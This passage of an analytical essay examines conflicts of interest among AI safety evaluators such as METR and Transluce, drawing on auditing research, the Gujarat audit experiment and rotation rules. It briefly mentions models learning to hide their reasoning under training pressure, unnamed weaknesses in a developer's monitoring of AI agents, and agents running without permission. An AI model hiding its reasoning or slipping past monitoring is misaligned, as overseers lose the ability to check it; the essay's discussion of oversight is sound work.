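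He, Pittman and colleagues (2017) studied ties between auditors and members of the audit committee, the part of the board that supervises the audit, at Chinese listed companies. Connected auditors issued fewer critical opinions, and their clients' reports had more irregularities. Such ties could also help, because a committee member who trusts the auditor may back them against management, but in this sample the harm outweighed any such benefit. An AI evaluator who reports to a friendly board committee instead of to managers may therefore still have a familiarity problem.

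The kind of tie may also matter. Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014) studied US companies whose audit committee members had social connections to the chief executive. Friendships were associated with more earnings manipulation and fewer auditor warnings that the company might fail, but more professional ties were not. This gives some reason to think that, when overseers need rapport, a good working relationship does less harm than a private friendship.

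None of these studies assigned ties at random. A company with something to hide may seek out an auditor it expects to be lenient, such as an old classmate. In that case the company was already in trouble before it chose the auditor, and replacing the auditor with a stranger might change little. Researchers can adjust for a company's size, debts and profits, but not for its managers' intentions. Two people who attended the same university may also never have met, and counting such pairs as connected would tend to hide the effect of real friendships. The bias in these studies runs in the same direction as in the laboratory results, but it is not possible to tell from them how much of it friendship causes.

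### Reputation, liability and training

Critics of moral seduction theory say that real auditors face restraints that no laboratory reproduces. A large accounting firm has hundreds of clients and would lose many of them if it were caught helping one cheat. Investors can sue it. Its staff learn detailed standards, document their work and have colleagues review it. The volunteers in the second and third experiments faced none of these restraints and no penalty for a wrong answer. The professionals in the first experiment rejected more than 70% of the doubtful accounts even when they imagined working for the company. Close ties can also bring expertise, since an auditor who has advised a client on its systems knows where to look for errors.

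A laboratory experiment supports part of this case. In King's (2002) auditing game, managers' reassuring messages led auditors to trust them too much. The bias disappeared when the auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on members to follow a common norm. To correct this bias, people may need colleagues who expect scepticism from them.

Moore and colleagues reply that reputation mainly protects the firm, while an individual partner's career may depend on keeping one client happy. Lawsuits come years later, if at all, and a 1995 US law reduced accounting firms' potential liability in securities fraud cases. Studies had not settled whether larger firms resist clients better. Arthur Andersen had a valuable reputation and lost everything, so the threat of ruin was real but did not prevent the failure. But one collapse cannot show how often such threats work, because audits in which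 the auditor stood firm seldom make the news.

Training seems to be a weaker restraint. In the first experiment of Moore and colleagues, years of experience made no difference to the auditors' answers, although most of the auditors were fairly young. Half the auditors worked out their own figures before seeing the company's, which is one of the theory's preferred remedies, but this order made no significant difference.

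The restraints probably reduce bias without removing it. The Chinese and American field studies found worse outcomes where social ties existed, even among licensed professionals with reputations to protect. The opposing case is strongest on the size of the effect, since this evidence doesn't show that closeness routinely makes experienced auditors approve accounts they would otherwise reject.

### Disclosing a conflict

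If an overseer can't avoid a tie, the usual advice is to declare it, so that readers can make allowances. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they saw briefly and from a distance, with help from an adviser who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers who were paid more for high estimates suggested about $20 on average if the conflict stayed secret, and about $24 if they knew it would be disclosed.

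The increase could have happened because advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or because they feel that a warned listener has no right to complain. Participants discounted the advice, but not enough to make up for the exaggeration, so their estimates were worse with disclosure than without it. Moore and colleagues add that people find it hard to ignore advice even when they know it is meant to manipulate them.

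Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) showed that people who hear about a conflict of interest directly from their adviser may trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing looks like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose one often turned it down, and their advice improved.

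This suggests that disclosure works best before an engagement, when the evaluating organisation can still send someone without the tie. A declaration in the finished report warns readers but doesn't let them calculate a correction. Someone who knows that a coin adviser earns more for high estimates at least knows which way to adjust, but a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at the company cannot tell whether "very low risk" should become "low risk" or stay as it is.

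### Ambiguous risks in a small community

Judging AI risk leaves more room for an overseer's preferences than answering most accounting questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR, the evaluator that has done much of the published work on Anthropic, but wrote in a personal capacity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Overseers of AI developers also get poorer feedback than auditors, whose mistakes may surface as corrected profit figures, because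 a year without a catastrophe is compatible with a risk of either 0.1% or 5%.

A survey inside Anthropic shows how a process can become biased without anyone intending it. In early 2026 the company asked 16 employees whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. After Anthropic followed up, all five changed their answers, and the company's report gave the result as 0 out of 16. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed this out and warned that the follow-up may have put pressure on the five, though METR was unsure how much. The five may have misunderstood the question. But if Anthropic followed up only with them, it could correct only the mistakes that overstated the model's abilities.

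METR's reviews are open to a similar question. METR assesses a report that Anthropic has written, much as an auditor assesses a client's accounts, and discusses its objections with Anthropic before publishing. During the exchanges over METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the number of significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. In the 2026 review, METR removed two significant and six minor issues after Anthropic revised its text.

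Both good oversight and moral seduction would produce falling numbers like these. There is clear evidence of good oversight. In 2025 Anthropic told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on its model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Other changes are harder to judge from outside. In 2026 METR dropped an objection about why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, because Anthropic explained the cause privately. The explanation may have been excellent, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement of it.

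The social ties that METR has disclosed, and the workplace it shares with some AI company staff, make that trust harder to give. Gyges compares the situation with auditing, where having lived with or dated the people under review would usually count as a conflict, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its ties publicly. Such a review could show outsiders which evaluators have close friends at which company, but not whether a friendship had changed a conclusion. METR says it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its assessments.

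METR's willingness to disagree in public is better evidence about its judgement than its ties to Anthropic alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also agreed that risk was low, but found the company's case far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but the three say that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed during its checks.

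These disagreements rule out simple deference, but METR may still have had a milder bias towards the company, since it accepted the main conclusion, that risk was low, in all four reviews. That conclusion may well have been right each time. Without an independent measure of the risk, there is no way to tell from the agreement whether METR's judgement was sound or whether it shared the company's assumptions.

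People in a small field who move between the same organisations are likely to share assumptions. Bak-Coleman gives the examples of a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another evaluator, Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Those ties make evaluators and company researchers more likely to overlook the same things, as US analysts and officials did over Cuba. They need not make anyone lenient, since many people in the movement consider AI extremely dangerous.

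Adding more evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. If two evaluators each have a 40% chance of misjudging a serious problem, and their errors are independent, both misjudge it 16% of the time. If they share the assumption that causes the error, the chance that both misjudge it stays near 40%. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish how their conclusions differ, but its wording would allow all the evaluators to come from the same community.

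An evaluation organisation could test the effect of familiarity directly and with relatively little effort. It could divide its staff into a team that talks to the company and a team that never does, give both the same documents and written answers, and have each record its conclusions before they confer. If the team in contact with the company were consistently more lenient, the organisation would have an estimate of how closeness affects its judgement. It would still have to check whether that team had learned something in conversation that justified the difference.

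## Who chooses, pays and readmits the overseer

An overseer with no friends at a company can still have reasons to please it. The company may have the power to select the overseer, pay it, and decide whether it comes back. Each of these powers can lead the overseer to soften its findings, even when relations are cordial and nobody makes a threat.

Selection can produce an undeserved pass even if no evaluator is lenient. Suppose a developer's safety claims deserve to fail, and each honest evaluator has a 20% chance of passing them by mistake. If the evaluators' errors are independent, a developer that quietly tries four of them has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of getting at least one pass to publish. It may not need to try several, because it can use past reports to avoid strict evaluators.

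An evaluator that is paid for its work wants the next contract. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities the banks were selling. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on how to organise private evaluation of AI, describes how a bank that missed the top grade at one agency would go to another. An agency could see that strict grading would lose it business, even if no bank said so. Investors ended up relying on top grades given to bundles of risky mortgages.

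A company that controls readmission has influence even over evaluators who take no money, because they can do little to evaluate internal systems without access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk of AI agents running without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design as well as smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

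METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might have dropped the weak claims anyway. Its offer to let any company withdraw silently is a bigger problem, because readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left when it disliked the findings. But fewer companies might have agreed to take part without that offer.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when a company loses these powers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already allowed the regulator to decertify an auditor for false reports and barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row.

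Regulators, auditors and plants still told researchers that the system's results were unreliable. A plant could reportedly buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower prices, some auditors had probably not taken the measurements at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system, which covered 233 plants, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

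- Random assignment: each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- Central payment: auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a pool of money raised for the study, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
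- Pay for accuracy: in the second year only, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Comparing the two sets of readings showed that 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of these were only just below it, presumably because a plant with very low readings would have attracted more attention than one that barely passed.

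Under the new system the rate of false passes was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. Auditors under the old system had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system removed between 50% and 70% of that gap. Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

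Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and the same firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest people. This also suggests that much of the misreporting was deliberate, since auditors know when they are inventing a reading. The bias in the experiments of Moore and colleagues, by contrast, was unconscious. The Gujarat results therefore show that better incentives can quickly reduce plain dishonesty, but not how much they would help with an evaluator who sincerely believes a slanted conclusion.

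The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and back-checks all started together. Pay for accuracy came a year later, but every auditor under the new system got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found signs that it helped in addition to the other changes, though not from a randomised comparison.

They argue that each part depended on the others. If the regulator had only raised the fee, plants could still have paid auditors extra to cheat. If it had only added back-checks, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors get rehired. If it had only assigned auditors at random, the fee would still have been below the cost of an audit, and auditors could not have done the work.

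Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can rerun a test of whether a model can break into a computer system, much as a second chemist can retest waste water, but it cannot check in the same way a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is very low. Paying evaluators for accuracy would also lead them to put more effort into checkable questions.

Assignment didn't guarantee an audit, either. In both years about 30% of the plants under the new system submitted no report, and the rate under the old system was similar. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that the rules applied to them, but others chose to risk a penalty.

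### How AI evaluators get their money

METR relies mainly on donations from foundations, pooled charitable funds and individuals. It also receives support from the UK government's AI Security Institute and a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers.

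METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from companies. Tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. METR took no payment for its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

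Free tokens for testing a developer's own model are much like an auditor's free access to the accounts. METR also accepts free tokens for its general research and engineering, and these are closer to a gift. If an evaluator comes to depend on them, the company can harm it by ending the arrangement.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows donations from developers and their employees if Transluce publishes the share of its revenue they supply. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations from the employees' personal holdings, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce may also accept computing credits and payment for evaluations if it discloses them, but by November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

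A company can't cancel its employees' donations after a bad report, as it could a contract. But employees of AI companies often own shares in their employer, which gives them a financial interest in how it is assessed, and Transluce would feel the loss of donations that make up more than a third of its revenue. The donors' interests also differ. Transluce is due to assess OpenAI, and the larger group of employee donors works for OpenAI's rival.

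Some evaluators are businesses. Curi reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. A large contractor can survive losing one client more easily than a small nonprofit can survive losing access to a leading developer. But the contractor may hope to sell the same client other services.

Ownership can complicate an overseer's independence. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, a competitor of OpenAI partly owns the company assessing it, which might make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI instead of too lenient. The investment alone doesn't show influence, and the public announcements do not state whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

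The owners of a for-profit evaluator can also sell it, whereas a nonprofit's staff cannot sell their employer. If a developer were considering buying the evaluator, the shareholders could gain far more from the sale than from any assessment fee. They would have a reason to avoid offending the developer even if the assessment were unpaid.

### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

Evaluators have tried to set common rules for such ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs according to Transluce's *Governance* page, published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Its main provisions on ownership, payment and disclosure concern:

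- Control: the developer under evaluation must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Policy: the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and put it into practice.
- Disclosure: the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. These include any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors.

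AEF-1 does not appear to forbid payment, since Transluce designed its policy to comply with the standard and that policy permits paid evaluations. Whether a paid evaluator counts as independent therefore depends largely on what counts as financial control. A developer that supplied 60% of an evaluator's income might control it without owning any shares, whereas one that supplied 2% probably would not. Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a developer has such control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which applies the standard to real evaluation projects, had to judge access and independence from observable signs because the contract terms were secret.

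In December 2026 Bak-Coleman argued that these rules leave wide gaps. AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by a competitor, so Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would only have to be disclosed. Two American heart associations have stricter rules, under which an expert with ties to a rival drug maker may join a panel's discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

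Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. He imagines an evaluator who shares a wealthy backer with the company he is assessing and worries that the company won't invite him back unless his report is glowing. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal either problem.

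Bak-Coleman's November essay describes a wider set of donor ties, in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies used a charity to fund the groups that monitor those companies. He suggests that such ties would fail METR's own version of the informed-outsider test. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, but he thinks the overall structure matters more than any individual's conduct.

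His point about future access is better supported, because METR itself has described the pressure. According to Bot Mutiny, METR again noted in its autumn assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its access to companies. This pressure did not stop METR from reporting in the same assessment that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the most informative evidence.

The donor ties are weaker evidence of softened findings. A shareholder who wanted a more favorable report would have to influence the evaluator's work, perhaps by hinting that a grant might not be renewed, and Bak-Coleman gives no example of this. A reasonable outsider would still want to know if a major donor had a large stake in a company under review. Evaluators could easily ask donors about such stakes and publish the answers.

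The evaluators can point to their own rules in reply. METR's ban on money from companies and their staff appears stricter than AEF-1. Transluce refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put areas of science off limits, and it holds no shares in AI developers. It also bars people from evaluating a developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in, including through a spouse or dependant.

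Stricter exclusion rules might also leave too few qualified people. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading developers are well suited to evaluate models. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. A ban on every such tie would have removed an experienced investigator. In the chain from problem to correction, such a ban might raise *j* a little but lower *s* a lot.

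This is a good reason to tolerate some ties, but it doesn't justify letting the developer choose among the experts, because somebody else can choose however small the pool is. The heart associations' rule also shows that an organisation can use an expert's knowledge without giving that person a say in the conclusion.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

The main proposals differ in which of the three powers they remove. The table compares typical versions of them with the unpaid assessments that METR and Transluce carry out.

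| Arrangement | Selects the evaluator | Pays | Decides on readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid assessment by a nonprofit | Developer | Mainly donors | Developer |
| Compulsory central fund | Fund administrator | Developers, through a fee | Fund administrator, if the law grants access |
| Assignment by a government body | Government body | Developer or the state | Government body |
| Licensed private verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer, who can switch verifier |
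| Compulsory liability insurance | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Insurer, as a condition of cover |

If a central fund pays evaluators, their income no longer comes directly from the developers they evaluate. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first capital. Companies could set this up without a new law, but they could also stop contributing.

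Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust, and this weakens its independence.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* therefore favours a compulsory fund. Developers would pay a fee under published rules, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original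 evaluators could block a repeat. This reserve could pay for something like Gujarat's back-checks.

The United States already collects compulsory fees of this kind. Companies fund the board that oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug makers' fees have helped pay for government review of their products. The chief obstacle for AI is that a compulsory fund needs legislation and several new institutions, while the Trump administration and leading developers favour a voluntary accord. A fund would also make every evaluator dependent on one administrator. If that administrator misjudged what good evaluation looks like, the mistake would spread to the whole field. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes combining funding and accreditation in one body, which would give the administrator even more power over evaluators.

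A government body could instead choose the evaluator while the company pays. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the authority can appoint the reviewer itself. When it does, the firm has no control over selection or readmission. This is the closest existing arrangement to Gujarat's random assignment.

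Critics doubt that officials know enough to choose evaluators well. Gujarat's auditors could be assigned at random because they all made the same standard measurements. But an evaluator who is expert in cyberattacks may know little about how a model behaves when unobserved, so somebody has to match skills to risks. A government that wants its national developers to win a race could also appoint undemanding evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a body with the narrower job of overseeing auditors under government-approved standards, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

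Supporters of licensed private verifiers also doubt officials' expertise. Under their proposals, the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance". Verifiers would know the technology better than an agency, and competition would push them to improve their methods.

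The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot program that may approve up to five verifiers. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards.

Under these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier, so verifiers could win business through leniency as easily as through skill. Credit ratings give some evidence of this. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who studied companies with two ratings, one from an agency paid by the companies it rates and one from an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

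A licence that the state can revoke should deter the worst conduct, but false reports were still common in Gujarat, where the regulator had a similar power. Legal protection for certified developers would make false reports more harmful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

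AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a system's danger has to pay the claims, whereas a verifier that wrongly passes the system may lose only its reputation. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to inspect carefully, charge riskier developers more and refuse to cover the riskiest. Developers could still shop around for a cheap policy, but an insurer that won their business by ignoring risks would lose money.

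This incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer has $5 billion and a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million a year, so it has little reason to spend more than that to prevent the disaster. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate such a risk. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked governments to decide whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurance looks better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to the catastrophes that most concern METR.

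Until a law settles who appoints evaluators, developers could give up some of their power by contract. A developer could commit to three rounds of assessment and let an outside body choose each round's evaluator from a list of qualified candidates. It could still break the agreement after a critical report, but it would have to do so openly, whereas now it can quietly decline to invite the evaluator back.

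## Rotation and cooling-off rules

An evaluator guaranteed several rounds of assessment has less reason to fear displeasing the company. But the evaluator also gets to know the staff better with each round, and may start hoping for a job at the company. Other professions limit long relationships through rotation, which replaces overseers after they have spent a fixed time with one organisation. They also use cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between overseeing an organisation and working for it or its competitor.

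### Replacing the person or the firm

An audit firm can put a new partner in charge of a client's audit, or the client can move to a new firm. A new partner has no friendships with the client's managers and did not approve last year's accounts, but still works for a firm that wants to keep the client and would rather not find mistakes in its own past audits. A new firm has no past approvals to defend, but it has no files on the client and no staff who know the client's habits.

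US law requires companies to change audit partners but not audit firms. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, limits the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to five consecutive years. In 2011 the board that oversees US auditors asked for comments on making companies change firms as well. Audit firms and many companies objected, the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the board dropped the idea. Since 2016 the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change both partners and firms.

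| Who must change | Longest term | Time away before returning |
|---|---|---|
| US lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other US partners with a substantial role | 7 years | 2 years |
| US audit firm | No limit | None |
| EU key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU audit firm | 10 years | 4 years |

EU member states can set shorter limits. They can also let a company keep its audit firm for up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or up to 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

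A maximum term does little to protect the independence of an auditor who is in the second year and may still hope for eight more. Moore and colleagues, who proposed the theory of moral seduction, would therefore fix the length of the contract. The client could not dismiss the auditor before it ends or rehire them afterwards. This would remove the hope of renewal as well as limit familiarity.

### What happens when auditors stay or leave

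The best-known evidence against forcing companies to change audit firms comes from *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings* (Myers, Myers and Omer, 2003), which examined about 42,000 company-years of US data from 1988 to 2000. It measured earnings quality using accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on estimates and timing instead of cash received. Unusually large accruals in either direction can mean that managers are manipulating profits. Accruals were less extreme at companies that had kept the same audit firm for longer, so long relationships did not seem to corrupt audits in general.

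However, the companies in this sample chose when to change auditors, and troubled companies may change more often. Suppose 80 sound companies each keep an auditor for ten years and 20 troubled ones change every two years. In a typical year, 16 of the sound companies and all 20 of the troubled ones are in their first two years with an auditor. Troubled companies make up 56% of these new relationships and none of the longer ones. A researcher would find worse accounts under new auditors even if the length of the relationship had no effect.

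When a law sets the date for changing auditors, a dispute over the accounts can't have caused the change. Comparisons of before and after a compulsory change are therefore better evidence of what a rotation rule would do. They are still imperfect, because everyone knows the change is coming and may behave differently beforehand.

South Korea made listed companies change audit firms between 2006 and 2010. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found no significant change in audit quality, as measured by accruals, but audit fees and hours rose. Companies that had not been forced to change also paid more, so the rule may not have caused the whole increase. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that incoming firms worked about 17% more hours in their first year than firms on continuing audits. A 2013 review by Ewelt-Knauer,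 Gold and Pott, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, found the research on forced changes inconclusive.

The case for replacing individual partners is somewhat better. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, studied about 1,000 Australian listed companies in 1995, before Australia required partners to rotate. Partners who had been in charge for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a financially distressed client might fail. Their clients were also somewhat more likely to narrowly reach a profit target, which can be a sign of manipulation, but their clients' accruals were no worse. Since partners and clients could choose how long to stay together, this study has the same weakness as the one by Myers and colleagues.

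Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied compulsory rotation in China, where the partners who sign an audit are limited to five years. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* uses a more direct measure of quality, the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft profits. Corrections were more frequent in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year.

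The increase in corrections in the successor's first year fits the usual argument for rotation, that a newcomer notices things the old partner had stopped questioning. That argument doesn't explain the increase in the departing partner's last year, because that partner knew the client as well as ever. The departing partner probably made more corrections because a successor was about to read the files and might find any mistakes left in them. Managers could also have submitted worse drafts in those years, but it's hard to see why they would do so just before a partner left.

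Research in the United States found less benefit. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used the audit regulator's data on many listed companies. They found no evidence that audits got worse over a partner's five-year term, and little sign that they improved when a new partner arrived. Audit hours fell over the term while fees rose, so new partners did put in extra work. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found no drop in misstated accounts after a US partner rotated, but companies discovered and announced more past misstatements, so at least some new partners seem to have caught errors that their predecessors missed.

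These results may be compatible. If long service harms auditors' judgement, much of the harm may take more than five years to appear. American partners leave by the end of their fifth year, so US data cannot show a later decline, and the Australian decline was among partners who had served more than seven years. Regulators, audit firms and cultures also differ between the three countries. The evidence gives some support to replacing individuals, mainly because a successor checks their work, but little to replacing whole firms.

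### The cost of learning a new organisation

Newcomers find fewer problems while they are still learning how an organisation works. If an evaluator needs four months to understand a developer's systems, learning takes up a third of a one-year term but only about 7% of a five-year term. If every evaluator left after a year, a third of them would still be learning at any given time.

Longer terms reduce this loss but give familiarity more time to grow. The chain from problem to correction shows the combined effect. In the earlier example, the close overseer with protections had an *s* of 0.8, an *a* of 0.6, and a *j* × *v* of 0.64. I now assume that *s* is only 0.4 during the four months of learning, which lowers its first-year average to 0.67. I also assume that *j* × *v* falls by a fixed amount each year after the first, as friendships form and past approvals accumulate. With these invented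 assumptions, the average chances of correction over a whole term are as follows.

| Length of term | Share spent learning | *j* × *v* falls by 0.02 a year | *j* × *v* falls by 0.04 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| 2 years | 17% | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| 3 years | 11% | 0.281 | 0.271 |
| 5 years | 7% | 0.278 | 0.259 |
| 10 years | 3% | 0.259 | 0.216 |

The best term is three years if judgement declines at the slower rate and two years if it declines at the faster one, but the differences between two, three and five years are small. Someone who has to set a limit without knowing the rate loses little by choosing about three years. Very long terms are more dangerous, but only if the decline continues. If an evaluator's judgement didn't decline at all, every replacement would be a loss.

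Overlapping terms can reduce the loss of knowledge when members rotate off. A team of six with three-year terms could replace two people a year, so that four always know the company and can teach the newcomers. Those four could also pass on mistaken assumptions, so new members might write down their own view of the main risks before reading the team's old reports.

### Rotation among AI evaluators

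Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could rotate between successive reviews of an AI company. They accept that each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems, and that the evaluation organisation would need enough staff to replace people. They also want embedded assessments to become continuous. That would leave no natural break between reviews, so someone would have to set a date for each person to leave.

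AI companies change their systems so quickly that even experienced evaluators have to keep relearning them. If an evaluator spends two months a year catching up, replacing them with a newcomer who needs four months loses only two more months of work. But other knowledge stays useful for longer, such as who really makes a decision or what the company promised after its last incident. An experienced evaluator may be the only outsider who remembers that a temporary exception was supposed to end six months ago.

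Four months could also be too long an estimate for a narrow task. In METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, a single evaluator took less than three weeks to find previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR said some of these would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A newcomer with good technical help may be able to test one system quickly, but will need longer to judge how the whole company manages risk.

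Current projects are much shorter than any audit term. Apollo Research plans to spend four months inside OpenAI, so a learning period of that length would take up the whole assessment. Its earlier joint research with OpenAI should shorten the learning period, but familiarity also starts to build during such research. A rotation rule for AI should therefore count a person's total time working with a company, not just the current contract.

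AI evaluators may also need to rotate after fewer years than auditors do. An audit partner makes most of the important judgements about a client once a year. An evaluator who sees a new model every few weeks could make as many in one year as the partner makes in five. The number of decisions matters more than the time if judgement declines mainly through a series of small concessions, but less if it declines mainly through friendship. Nobody has measured either effect among AI evaluators, so a term copied from auditing would be a guess.

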